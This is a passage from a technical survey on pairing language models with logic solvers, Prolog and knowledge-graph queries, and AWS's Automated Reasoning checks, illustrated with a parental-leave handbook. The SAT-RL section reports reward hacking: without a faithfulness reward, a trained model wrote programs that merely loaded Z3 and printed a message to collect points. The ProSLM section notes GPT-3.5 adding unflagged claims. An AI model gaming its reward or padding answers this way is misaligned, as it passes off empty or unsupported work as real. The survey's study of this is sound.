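A first-order prover suits statements that mix "all" and "some", such as "Every Swede has a mother" or, in an example from Logic-LM, "A Czech person wrote a book in 1946". It does not need a list of the people or books. An SMT solver is better when the problem involves numbers or counting, as in "Xena and exactly three other technicians repair radios".

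A constraint solver suits problems in which each unknown has a limited set of possible values. Logic-LM's example has five books on a shelf, each in a position from 1 to 5, with the blue one to the right of the yellow one. The solver tries a position for one book, rules out positions for the others and backtracks if a book has no possible positions left. It returns an arrangement instead of a proof. A manager could use this kind of search to decide which employees can take leave in which month without leaving a shift empty, though the handbook question doesn't need it.

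Pan and colleagues were able to choose one engine in advance for each set of test problems because they knew what kind of problem each set contained, but users' questions do not come sorted by type. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) mixed five sets and had a language model pick one of four engines for each problem. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked the expected engine for 98.0% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 99.3%. *SymbolLKG* (2026) also chooses an engine for each problem.

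Translating problems for the chosen engine proved much harder than choosing the engine. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, picked the expected engine 97.7% of the time, but the system using it answered only 12.6% of the problems correctly. Xu and colleagues attribute 60% to 80% of the small models' errors to invalid formalizations. After Qwen was trained further on GPT-4o's translations, the system answered 50.1% correctly.

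The best engine for a problem may be a poor choice if the language model makes many errors in that engine's language. In a study by He and Wang, GPT-4o made considerably more syntax errors in Prolog than in Python when it had no example to copy, probably because it had seen far more Python in training. On one set of arithmetic problems, its Prolog programs gave the right answer 49% of the time on the first attempt and 71% when it could retry up to ten times after syntax errors. With one well-written example in the prompt, the first attempt was right 73% of the time.

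### Three designs from 2023

Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM all appeared in 2023, and each dealt differently with the language model's unreliable translations.

When a solver rejected a formula, Logic-LM returned the formula to the language model with the solver's error message and some examples of common mistakes, and the model tried again. If the solver still could not run the formula, the system used the language model's own chain of thought instead. Pan and colleagues tested Logic-LM with GPT-4 and two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation. The system used four engines: Pyke for if-then rules, Prover9 for first-order logic, a Python package for constraints, and Z3 for the law school puzzles.

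On those puzzles, known as AR-LSAT, GPT-4 answered 35.1% correctly with a chain of thought and 43.0% with Logic-LM. Before any repair, only 32.6% of Logic-LM's translations ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. The solver therefore produced fewer than half of the system's correct answers, and the fallback produced the rest. Using error messages to repair translations raised the share that ran to 39.8%, but accuracy on those translations fell to 58.8%. Error messages can help fix a missing bracket, but a translation that changes "at least" to "more than" still runs, so it produces no error message.

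LINC had a language model translate the same problem ten times with some randomness. Prover9 returned "true", "false" or "uncertain" for each translation, and LINC chose the most common verdict, ignoring translations with syntax errors. Suppose eight translations of the handbook require at least 12 months' service and two require more than 12. For an employee with exactly 12 months, the prover returns "true" eight times and "uncertain" twice, so the majority verdict is correct. Voting corrects occasional mistakes like this one, but if the model misreads the sentence the same way most of the time, the majority verdict will be wrong.

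Olausson and colleagues tested LINC with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarCoder+, an open model with 15.5 billion weights. On a sample from ProofWriter, a set of machine-generated rule problems, LINC reached 96.4% accuracy with GPT-3.5 and 98.3% with GPT-4. Having the models write the formulas and then answer without the prover brought no apparent benefit, so the gain came from the prover. On ProofWriter, GPT-3.5 with chain of thought did no better than guessing once a proof needed more than one step, whereas with LINC its accuracy was nearly perfect at every proof length.

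In SatLM, Ye and colleagues had the language model write a declarative specification, which states the conditions an answer must meet and leaves the method to Z3. Most earlier systems that used code had the model write a program that computes the answer step by step. If the problem is to find *x* − 2 given that *x* + *y* = 3 and *x* − *y* = 1, the SatLM model only has to copy the equations. Z3 finds *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, so the answer is 0. To write an ordinary Python program, the model would first have to do the algebra.

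The SatLM experiments used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code. On a standard set of school arithmetic problems, SatLM scored 71.8% and ordinary Python programs 72.7%, so the solver made almost no difference. The solver did help on the problems in that set that need several simultaneous equations, where the text does not suggest the order of the steps. On those, SatLM scored 69.4% and Python programs 43.4%.

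Z3 also gives more informative feedback than a Python interpreter. It can report that the conditions conflict or that more than one answer fits, and either result suggests a bad translation. SatLM could use these reports to decline to answer.

The original results below are percentages of correct answers. FOLIO is a set of first-order logic problems written by experts, and PrOntoQA is a set of generated problems about fictional characters.

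| System | Language model | Test | Chain of thought | With the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, Pan and colleagues | GPT-4 | PrOntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| Logic-LM, Pan and colleagues | GPT-4 | FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Logic-LM, Pan and colleagues | GPT-4 | AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| LINC, Olausson and colleagues | StarCoder+ | FOLIO | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| LINC, Olausson and colleagues | GPT-4 | FOLIO | 75.3 | 72.5 |
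| SatLM, Ye and colleagues | code-davinci-002 | ProofWriter | 80.1 | 99.7 |
| SatLM, Ye and colleagues | code-davinci-002 | AR-LSAT | 23.5 | 35.0 |

All of these language models are long out of date, and the rows cannot be compared across systems because the systems used different prompts and samples. Even in 2023, the engine did not always help the strongest model. GPT-4 did clearly worse with Logic-LM on PrOntoQA. It also did slightly worse with LINC on FOLIO, but that difference could have been due to chance.

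### How later systems use the solver

Newer systems use more of the solver's output. Ishay and Lee run the language model's program in clingo, an engine for answer set programming, and show the model the output even when there is no error. The model then accepts the result or rewrites the program. An impossible result, such as a seating plan with two people in one chair, can expose a mistranslation that causes no error. But because the language model is checking its own work, it may miss the mistake.

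Ni and colleagues combine voting with a check by the solver. A language model drafts several plans in ordinary language for representing a problem, then writes a program from each. The system discards any program for which the solver finds that no answer option fits, or that more than one does, and chooses an answer by a vote among the rest. With GPT-4 on AR-LSAT and no fallback to a chain of thought, this method scored 78.4%, compared with 19.6% for Logic-LM and 37.8% for LINC. All three used the same language model, so the improvement came from the pipeline. The check depends on the exam's guarantee that exactly one option is right. If an employee asks a question that the handbook leaves open, the solver may correctly find that both "yes" and "no" are possible, and the check would then discard a correct program.

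One bad formula can stop an entire program from running, so *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) translates smaller pieces into logic. The language model first writes a proof in ordinary language, listing the premises behind each step, and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain. The theorem prover Prover9 checks each step as a separate problem, and the system keeps the steps that pass. If the model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover uses the premises and the steps that passed to try to prove the claim, then its negation. In tests with five recent models, this procedure corrected 326 wrong answers and made 19 correct answers wrong.

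Canoğlu and Qara's system keeps a verdict of "true" or "false" even if the prover could not confirm the steps behind it. If the model answered that Dana is entitled to leave, the user would receive that answer whether or not a proof existed. The system gains accuracy by using the prover where the model is uncertain, but it cannot guarantee that a solver has confirmed every definite answer.

Liu and Srivastva instead try to screen out bad translations with VeriTrans, which translates each formula back into English and accepts it only if the wording is close enough to the original. At their chosen threshold, it accepted about 68% of 2,100 logic puzzles, and roughly 94% of the accepted ones had the correct result. Without the threshold, the figure was 94.5%, so on this test the screening reduced coverage without making the accepted answers more reliable.

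### Training with solver feedback

Most of these systems rely on the language model's general training for its skill at writing logic. *From Reasoning to Code* (2025) observes that models are much better at mainstream languages such as Python than at Prolog, for which there are few human-written examples. It therefore trains small open models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for the same problem, a Prolog interpreter runs and scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) reports that, with the same starting model and data, this kind of training gave 56% higher accuracy than imitating examples.

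*Mathesis* (2025) applies a similar idea to mathematics, training a translator to favor formal statements that a theorem prover can prove. It first discards candidates that fail a check of their meaning. This check matters because a mistranslated theorem may be easier to prove than the original.

*SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the training score doesn't measure meaning. Sun and Meel trained small Qwen3.5 models on puzzles that ask whether a set of conditions can all hold. During training, a model could call a solver, read the result and call it again before answering. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost slightly more than 1, so guessing between "yes" and "no" lost points on average. The model earned another 0.1 each for a readable answer and a solver program that ran.

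The largest addition was a full point for a faithful formalization. The puzzles were generated from logical formulas, so the training program had the correct formula, *F*, and could compare it with the model's version, *G*. It asked Z3 whether any situation could make one true and the other false:

```
( G ∧ ¬F ) ∨ ( ¬G ∧ F )
```

If Z3 found no such situation, the two formulas were equivalent, even if they were written differently. This is proof by refutation again, used here to check the translation instead of the answer.

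When Sun and Meel removed the point for faithfulness from the score, the model sometimes wrote programs that only loaded Z3 and printed a message. These programs ran, so they earned the 0.1 points without solving anything. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 91.2%, and the share of formalizations equivalent to the correct one fell from 94.0% to 80.6%. The model therefore sometimes reached the right answer with the wrong formula, which is especially likely when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no".

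With the full score, the Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights outperformed Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger general model that solved 93.0% of the same puzzles. The skill carried over only partly to a collection of other puzzles, where the trained model scored 59.9%, up from 33.9% before training, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5%.

A company handbook does not come with a correct formula to check a translation against. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) tries to do without one in planning problems, where the formal text describes the possible actions and the goal. During training, one language model writes the description, judges whether it is faithful and repairs it, learning only from a solver's feedback. In the paper's tests, this made the descriptions more faithful and increased the number of problems solved.

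Solver feedback can also train a model to reason without a solver. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each reasoning step in both English and logic, and Z3 scores the steps. A step is valid if it is consistent with the premises and its denial contradicts them. To earn the reward, a step must also be new, meaning that earlier steps do not already imply it. This keeps the model from earning rewards by restating what it has already proved. On logic-grid puzzles with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, removing the reward for new steps lengthened successful solutions from about 22 steps to 35 and cut accuracy from 73.7% to 61.4%.

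After this training, the model answers new problems without Z3. A company that used such a model would not need to run a solver, but it would have only the reasoning of a model trained on proofs, not a proof that Dana is entitled to leave.

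## How does a language model get answers from a stored knowledge base?

When a company's leave rules and staff records are already in a knowledge base, the language model only has to translate the question into a query, a formal request that a database or inference engine can run. That leaves much less text to mistranslate. But the query has to use the exact names in the knowledge base, which the person asking rarely knows.

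### From a question to a query

Suppose Dana works in the payroll department with Omar, a full-time employee with 30 months' service, and Lee, the contractor. In Prolog, their records and the first handbook rule look like this:

```
employee(dana).   full_time(dana).  months(dana, 14).  works_in(dana, payroll).
employee(omar).   full_time(omar).  months(omar, 30).  works_in(omar, payroll).
contractor(lee).                    months(lee, 20).   works_in(lee, payroll).

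entitled(X) :- employee(X), full_time(X), months(X, M), M >= 12.
```

The sign ":-" means "if", so the last line gives the conditions under which X is entitled to leave.

A manager types, "Who else in Dana's department can take parental leave?" The system first has to connect the name "Dana" to the entry `dana`, a step known as entity linking. It then matches the phrases in the question to the relations in the knowledge base, which is relation linking. Here "in Dana's department" corresponds to `works_in`, and "can take parental leave" to `entitled`. With these names, the language model can write the query:

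```
?- works_in(dana, D), works_in(X, D), entitled(X), X \= dana.
```

D stands for the unknown department and X for the unknown person. The last condition, that X is not Dana, translates the word "else". Prolog finds in Dana's record that D is payroll, then looks for other people whose records also list payroll. Combining two stored facts through a shared value is called a join.

No record contains `entitled(omar)`, so Prolog applies the rule. Omar is an employee, works full-time and has 30 months' service, above the minimum of 12, so he qualifies. Lee fails the first condition. The result is X = omar, which the language model can word as "Omar can take parental leave."

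The engine has added a fact that nobody entered. If Omar moves to part-time work and someone updates his record, the same query will stop returning him, without anyone having to correct a list of entitled staff. Answering that "Omar is the only one" would require a closed-world assumption about Lee, whose own contract might grant leave.

Knowledge graphs more often use SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs stored as triples, or Cypher, a language for graphs in which both entities and relations can carry properties such as dates. In SPARQL, the manager's question looks like this, where "a" means "is a member of the class":

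```
SELECT ?x WHERE {
  :dana  :worksIn  ?d .
  ?x     :worksIn  ?d .
  ?x     a         :EntitledToLeave .
  FILTER (?x != :dana)
}
```

Many graph databases would return nothing for this query because they search only stored triples. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), for example, ran every graph in *What Does an Ontology Catch?* on a database that does no reasoning. The company could add a reasoner, which is an inference engine for ontologies, or apply its rules in advance and store all the results. It could also let the language model write the rule's conditions into each query, but the conditions might then vary from one query to the next.

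### Finding the right names

Linking is harder in a large public graph such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit and which identifies everything by a code. The film *Pulp Fiction* is Q104123 and the relation "director" is P57. A language model may not remember such codes correctly, so Walter and Bast (2026), in *GRISP*, have a small model write the query with ordinary phrases in their place. For "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?" the draft is essentially this:

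```
SELECT ?place WHERE {
  "Pulp Fiction"  "director"        ?d .
  ?d              "place of birth"  ?place .
}
```

The program then replaces the phrases one at a time. A search for "Pulp Fiction" finds both the film and the general term "pulp fiction", and the model picks the film. For "director", the program retrieves the relations that the film has in the graph, and the model chooses only from those. The program handles "place of birth" in the same way. If the model had picked the general term, the program would have found no plausible relation for "director" and gone back to try the film. The finished query returns Knoxville, the birthplace of Quentin Tarantino.

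A query can also fail because of a small difference in a name. In *CypherGuard*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a query for films from the "United States" that runs but returns nothing because the graph stores the country as "United States of America". Their program, CypherGuard, takes a word from the failed name, finds stored names that contain it, and shows them to the language model before the next attempt. Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference*, reviewed nine systems and found that most ignored such mismatches, while three matched names by similarity of meaning.

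The model needs a description of the graph to choose the right relation, and the published ontology is not always the best description. Orzechowski and colleagues tested seven models on UniProt, a knowledge graph about proteins. Their answers were about 2 percentage points more accurate when the prompt contained an automatic summary of the classes and relations in the data than when it contained the published ontology. The published ontology of Rhea, a second biological graph in the study, omits four relations that each appear at least 15,000 times in the data.

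### The engine's result as the answer

A system can return the result of the query directly, perhaps inserted into a fixed sentence. If the query correctly expresses the question, the answer is exactly what follows from the knowledge base, though the stored facts themselves may be false.

*LP-LM* (Wu and Liu, 2025) takes this design further and uses no language model. Its program parses English with a hand-written grammar that gives each possible reading of a sentence a probability, and keeps the most probable one. It turns "Bob runs" into a Prolog term, roughly `run(bob)`, and stores it. It turns "Who runs?" into `run(X)`, and Prolog finds the stored term that matches, so X is Bob.

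LP-LM can answer only from one statement at a time, and someone must have entered that statement. Wu and Liu acknowledge that it can do simple retrieval but not reasoning, so it could not work out that Omar is entitled to leave. Somebody also has to write a grammar rule for every new sentence pattern. Wu and Liu suggest that a language model could first reduce complicated sentences to their core facts, but this would bring back some of the risk they wanted to avoid.

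The "no hallucinations" in the paper's title means only that LP-LM is faithful to its knowledge base, so it will repeat a false entry as readily as a true one. In one example, Wu and Liu entered the statement that fir trees can grow in human lungs, then asked what can grow in human lungs. LP-LM repeated the statement. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini rejected it and listed things like infections and tumours, which Wu and Liu count as hallucination. The chatbots did fail to answer from the statement they had just received, but most users would prefer their answer.

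QuLIO-XR, presented in *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs inference for Semi-Explainable Systems based on Large Language Models* (Longo, Santamaria and colleagues, 2024), adds both a reasoner and a language model. It uses hand-written rules to translate English statements into OWL 2, the current version of the Web Ontology Language, and English questions into SPARQL. For example, it turns "When Robert drinks wine, Robert is happy" into a rule. If another entry records that Robert drinks wine, the reasoner can place Robert in the class of happy people. To answer "Colonel West is a criminal?", the system checks whether Colonel West belongs to the class of criminals, and the answer can be "yes" even if nobody entered that fact.

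A 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, trained for this task, then puts the result into a sentence. On 100 new examples, three annotators judged an average of 97% of its sentences acceptable. When the graph contains no answer, QuLIO-XR passes the question to a second copy of Llama 2, which answers from what it learned in training. The annotators accepted 65% of that copy's answers to 100 general questions. A user therefore needs to know which part of the system produced an answer. Longo and colleagues did not measure how often the translation into SPARQL was correct, although in a system like this that matters more than the wording.

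### Derived facts as context for the model

For many questions, a knowledge base has relevant facts but no exact answer. The engine can then derive those facts and put them in the language model's prompt. *ProSLM* (Vakharia, Kufeldt and colleagues, 2024) does this with GPT-3.5 and a Prolog knowledge base about the University of California, Santa Cruz.

To answer "Is the pool busy?", GPT-3.5 writes the query `status(pool, 1100, monday, Y)`. Prolog works backwards from this goal through its rules. It finds that the pool is outdoors and that it is open at 11:00 on a Monday, because its hours are 9:00 to 19:00. The rule then returns the weather as the relevant fact. A live reading shows that it is sunny, and GPT-3.5 replies that the pool may be busy because students might want to cool off.

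The goals that Prolog checked form a tree, which explains why the weather matters. But the final conclusion that the pool is busy was only a reasonable guess by GPT-3.5, not something Prolog derived.

In two other examples, GPT-3.5 added details that Prolog had not derived, without flagging them. For "Where should I dine today?", Prolog combined the user's taste for Thai food with Monday's lunch menus and returned "stevenson". GPT-3.5 recommended Stevenson and added that it has a café and a market. For "Where can I study?", Prolog returned only that the place should be quiet and have wifi, and GPT-3.5 supplied the name of a library. These additions may well be true, but the chain of reasoning that makes the system trustworthy does not support them.

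ProSLM can also use the knowledge base to validate a statement. When ChatGPT named three dining halls on the campus, the system split the answer into four claims. Prolog confirmed two of the halls but returned "false" for the third, Cowell/Stevenson, and for the claim that there were three in total. Vakharia and colleagues warn that "false" may mean only that the knowledge base is incomplete. In this case the cause may have been a name mismatch, because the claim used `cowell_stevenson` and the lunch menus use `stevenson`. The paper demonstrates the system on a few questions and gives no measure of its accuracy.

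### Exploring the graph step by step

In a third design, the language model chooses which relations to follow through the graph. Wagner and colleagues describe Think-on-Graph, in which a program starts from the entities in the question and retrieves the relations attached to them. The model picks the most promising relations, and the program follows them to new entities. The program repeats these steps until the model indicates that there are enough facts to answer the question.

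For the manager's question, such a system might go from Dana to payroll, from payroll to Omar and Lee, and then to their employment records. A user can check every step, because each is a stored fact. But the model may not follow every relevant path. In a department of 200 people, it might stop after finding three who qualify, whereas a correct query returns everyone who qualifies. The model also has to apply the leave rule itself.

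Eight of the nine systems in the review put facts from the graph into the prompt, and one returned the entity it found as the answer. None of the graphs used a formal logic. Much of the research on combining language models with knowledge graphs is therefore about finding and connecting stored facts, without using an inference engine to derive new ones.

A model can also use what it learns from exploring the graph to write a query. *GRASP* (2025) describes an earlier system by Walter and Bast in which a large model searches the graph and tries out queries until it settles on one. The database then computes the complete result, so the model doesn't have to collect the answer piece by piece.

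Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026), in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*, object that systems that explore a graph often rediscover its structure for every new question. These systems may need dozens of steps and sometimes never settle on a query. Their system, SPARQL-LLM, first collects a description of the graph and similar questions with their queries, then calls the language model a fixed number of times. It came first among eight entries in the challenge.

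### How often is the query right?

Researchers usually run the model's query and compare its result with that of a reference query. Exact match gives credit only if the two results are identical. F1 gives partial credit, based on the share of returned items that are correct and the share of correct items that the query returned. Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni (2026), in *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation*, prefer F1 because the reference queries have faults too. In one of their examples, the question is which equipment a factory needs, but the reference query also returns each item's type. A model that returned only the equipment would score zero on exact match.

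The table gives percentages. "Prompt only" means the model received the question and a description of the graph. The last column adds the method each paper proposes or tests.

| Test | Language model | Source | Measure | Prompt only | With added method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CypherBench | GPT-5.4 mini | Chen and colleagues | Exact match | 63.4 | 88.5 |
| CypherBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chen and colleagues | Exact match | 71.8 | 94.7 |
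| Neo4j Text2Cypher | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chen and colleagues | Exact match | 56.6 | 62.5 |
| CypherBench | GPT-5.5 | Cazzaro and colleagues | F1 | 88.8 | – |
| Text2GQL-Bench | GPT-5.5 | Cazzaro and colleagues | F1 | 65.3 | – |
| CypherBench | Qwen3.5, 4 billion weights | Cazzaro and colleagues | F1 | 30.4 | 83.0 |
| DBpedia, English | GPT-5.2 | Smeros and colleagues | F1 | – | 71.9 |
| Company graph, English | GPT-5.2 | Smeros and colleagues | F1 | – | 85.1 |
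| QALD-10 (Wikidata) | GPT-4.1 | Walter and Bast | F1 | – | 71.9 |
| SPINACH (Wikidata) | GPT-4.1 | Walter and Bast | F1 | – | 43.9 |

On CypherBench, whose graphs come from Wikidata, adding CypherGuard made more difference than using a stronger model. CypherGuard gives the model examples of correct queries and 14 rules for avoiding common mistakes. Another model wrote the rules after studying failures on different graphs. CypherGuard also corrects some faults automatically and lets the model try up to three times to repair a query that fails or returns nothing. GPT-5.4 mini with CypherGuard scored almost 17 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 without it. The repairs mattered most, and removing them lowered the score by 10.8 points. CypherGuard helped much less on the Neo4j test, where neither model reached 63%.

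Scores also depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% on CypherBench and 65.3% on Text2GQL-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed nearly the same gap. Cazzaro and colleagues ran both models with reasoning mode off, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

The small Qwen model improved because it was trained on pairs of questions and queries generated automatically for the graph it had to search. On ZOGRASCOPE, a test about crime investigations, it scored 77.8% and beat both large models. A company that cannot send its staff records to an outside provider could run a model of this size on its own computers.

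Training helps less when there are few examples. Walter and Bast's 7-billion-weight model scored 80.4% on WikiWebQuestions, a set of mostly simple questions, compared with 75.4% for GRASP with GPT-4.1. On QALD-10, with only 412 training examples, it scored 38.9%, compared with 71.9% for GRASP on the same questions.

Published scores for systems that explore a graph should be read with particular caution. GraphWalker, one such system, was scored with a measure that counts an answer as partly right if it shares words with the correct one. When Walter and Bast reran GraphWalker on 200 questions, it scored 89.1% by that measure and 42.2% by their own.

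All these tests mainly measure how well a system finds, joins, filters and counts stored facts. They provide little evidence of how well it answers questions like the manager's, which also require an engine to apply a rule.

### Where the errors come from

Most wrong queries run without an error. On CypherBench, 93.5% of the queries that GPT-5.4 mini wrote without help ran, but only 63.4% gave the right result. Orzechowski and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. In their test on UniProt, only 2.5% of the wrong answers were empty, and almost all the others looked plausible.

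The most common mistake seems to be choosing the wrong relation or chain of relations. In one study, two annotators examined 64 wrong answers that automatic checks had missed, and agreed on the cause of 41. Of these, 21 came from queries that took a wrong path through the graph, 13 from a wrong filter or scope, and only 2 from a wrong fixed value, such as the wrong entity. The researchers had generated the questions from the graph, which probably made the names easier to link to entities than those in real users' questions.

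To separate linking errors from structural ones, Walter and Bast gave their program the correct structure of each query and left only the names to fill in. Its score on QALD-10 rose from 39.6% to 86.9%. The small model therefore lost some points by linking names incorrectly, but far more by writing queries with the wrong structure. Longer queries leave more room for such mistakes. In Cazzaro and colleagues' analysis of their own models, 20% of queries about a single entity contained errors, compared with 40% of those that connected five.

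A query can also use the right entity and relation and still be wrong because of how the graph stores its facts. Chen and colleagues give the example "How many countries does Germany maintain diplomatic relations with?" The graph stores most of these relations twice, once in each direction. A query that ignores direction counts those partners twice, and the mistake isn't apparent from the resulting number. CypherGuard catches this by measuring in advance how often each relation also appears in reverse.

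A correct query can still fail because the knowledge base lacks the fact. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) examines 15 failed attempts to answer questions from Wikidata. For "Who is the publisher of Writers & Lovers book?", the model identified the right book, but Wikidata had no publisher for it. For "Did John Prine win a Grammy for Fair & Square?", Wikidata recorded the Grammy but did not connect it to the album. A system that treats an empty result as "no" would tell the user that Prine did not win. In some of the other failures, the model answered from its own memory, which can reintroduce the hallucinations the system was built to prevent.

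A missing fact can be even harder to notice when a query returns a list than when it returns "no". If nobody had entered Omar's length of service, the Prolog query would leave him out, and the manager would see a shorter list with no warning that a record was incomplete.

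## How can stored rules check what a language model writes?

A company can also let a chatbot answer in its own words and use the stored rules only to check the reply. ProSLM, the Prolog system built for questions about Santa Cruz, does a simple version of this, but it returns "false" for any claim it cannot prove.

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks service distinguishes unproved claims from false ones. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described its design, and An, Bayless and colleagues later revised the paper. Nearly all of these researchers work at AWS.

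Suppose Dana writes, "I'm a full-time employee with 14 months' service. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot answers "Yes". The service divides the exchange into premises, which are the facts that set the scene, and claims, which are the statements to check. Together with the handbook rules, they look like this:

```
Rules:     isEmployee ∧ isFullTime ∧ serviceMonths ≥ 12 → isEntitled
           isContractor → ¬isEmployee
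Premises:  isEmployee ∧ isFullTime ∧ serviceMonths = 14
Claim:     isEntitled
```

The rules no longer begin with "for every x", because the variables describe whichever person the conversation is about. An and colleagues left quantifiers out, reasoning that policies written for ordinary readers don't need complicated ones.

The solver can now return one of four verdicts. The service returns one of three other results when it has no reliable translation to test or the input is more than it can process.

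| Verdict | When the service returns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the claim | "Dana is entitled to leave" |
| Invalid | The rules and premises entail the opposite | "Dana is not entitled to leave" |
| Satisfiable | They entail neither | "Lee is not entitled to leave" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | "As both a contractor and an employee, Lee is entitled to leave" |
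| Translation ambiguous | Several translations of the text disagree | "They can take leave", when "they" could be Dana or Lee |
| No translations | The text doesn't match any of the policy's variables | "The canteen opens at noon" |
| Too complex | The input exceeds the service's limits | A very long answer about dozens of benefits |

The solver first checks for an "impossible" case, because contradictory premises would let it prove any claim. An answer with several claims gets the worst of their verdicts.

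The rules still don't settle Lee's case. The most accurate reply, "The handbook doesn't settle this", would probably not be translated, because the variables describe staff and not the handbook.

### Extracting rules from the handbook

To create the rules, the service splits the policy document into passages. A language model looks in each passage for statements that logic can express, then writes variables and rules for them. If a rule has a syntax error, the model receives the error and tries again.

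The service then has to merge the vocabularies of all the passages. If one page of the handbook has "months of service" and another has "tenure", the two variables should become one. Otherwise a rule about tenure won't apply to someone who mentions only months of service. The program joins variables with similar meanings and renames different ones that share a name. An and colleagues obtained 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document.

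Few people would read that many rules carefully, so the service provides several aids, including a fidelity report that AWS designed for experts who know the policy but not formal logic. The report breaks the document into single statements and links each rule to the statements that support it. It also gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for how much of the document the rules cover and one for how faithfully they represent it. An HR manager who saw "at least 12 months" beside a rule requiring more than 12 could spot the error, even though one wrong comparison sign might hardly change the scores.

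The solver can also generate test cases from the rules for a manager to check. It might produce a full-time employee with exactly 12 months' service who is not entitled to leave. The handbook does entitle this employee to leave, so a manager who rejects the case has found the faulty rule. These tests isolate errors in the rules because no language model has to translate the case.

Each variable also needs a description in ordinary language, which the translating models use to match the user's words to the variable. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. If a user mentions "2 years" and the description is only "How long the employee has worked", the models may not convert the figure to 24 months. Adding an instruction to convert years to months removes this ambiguity.

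Exceptions cause more trouble. An and colleagues tested the service on Ryanair's refund policy, which begins by refusing refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. It later lists special circumstances in which such passengers can get one, such as being denied boarding by the airline. A reader takes the later passage as an exception, but the service extracted two unconditional rules, one refusing the refund and one granting it. It therefore labelled a correct answer about denied boarding "impossible", though it did identify the two conflicting rules. Ordinary logic has no defaults of the kind that answer set programming offers, so somebody has to write each exception into the general rule.

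The policy was also unclear in places. For example, it offers a refund after a delay of at least five hours but does not specify whether passengers who still travelled can claim it, which only the airline can settle. The whole revision took several hours.

AWS has since automated part of this work. AWS's June 2026 announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, describes one procedure that changes a policy until it passes the customer's tests and another that rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguous translations. A policy that passes every test may still contain a wrong rule that no test covers.

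### Translating each answer more than once

Language models also translate the conversation and can make mistakes there too, so the service has several models (three in the paper's tests) translate the same text independently. A solver then compares the translations. A translation's confidence score is the share of all translations that support the same "if premises, then claim" statement without contradicting the premises.

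If two models translate the reply to Dana as "isEntitled" and the third as "not isEntitled", the first translation has a confidence of 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default all three must agree, so the verdict is "translation ambiguous". The customer can lower the confidence threshold, which produces more definite verdicts but also more wrong ones.

LINC also used repeated translations, but it voted on the prover's final verdicts. Two translations with different meanings can lead to the same verdict by coincidence, and comparing the formulas themselves reveals the difference. Neither method helps when every model makes the same mistake. If Dana had written "almost a year" and all three models had translated it as 12 months, the confidence score would be 1.0, the maximum.

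### Using the verdict to improve the answer

The service does not block anything. As AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains, it reports its findings, and the customer's own software decides whether to show the answer, have the model rewrite it or ask the user for more information. (AWS Greenlight, a related service in preview, does block: it checks the actions of AI agents against company rules and stops those that break them, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*.)

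A "valid" or "invalid" finding comes with the rules that prove or contradict the claim. A "satisfiable" finding comes with two scenarios, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Suppose the language model writes "You can take parental leave" to someone who has mentioned only that they have 14 months' service. The person might work full time in one scenario and part time in the other, so the language model can ask which applies.

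An and colleagues give a harder example, about admission to a park. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly answers that it isn't. Entry costs $35.75 with the usual 40% discount for seniors, but visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents on the dollar and pay up to half the admission fee with them. Using credits cuts the discount to 25%, but $15 of credits costs only $9, so the total falls to $35.34 with tax.

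The solver found this combination and labelled the chatbot's answer "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both dismissed the credits because of the smaller discount, and so judged the answer correct. Most people who saw the calculation would call the chatbot wrong, since the visitor is free to buy credits. The solver treats that choice as a missing fact, so it does not label the answer wrong.

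An and colleagues tested the feedback by having a language model revise answers about the policies of six businesses, after people had corrected the extracted rules. The share of answers that the service labelled "valid" rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Within five rounds, 83.3% of the "invalid" answers and 68.8% of the "satisfiable" ones became "valid", but only 24.6% of the ambiguous ones and none of the "impossible" ones did. The fault in those last two groups often lies in the rules, so rewriting the answer does little good.

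The service itself judged these revisions, which makes the rise hard to interpret. A separate test included 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the source document. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service passed an answer to one of the 14. Judging with three calls to a language model instead passed answers to nine, and three other judging methods passed answers to all 14.

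### How reliable is a "valid" verdict?

The paper's main result is a soundness above 99%. An and colleagues define soundness as

```
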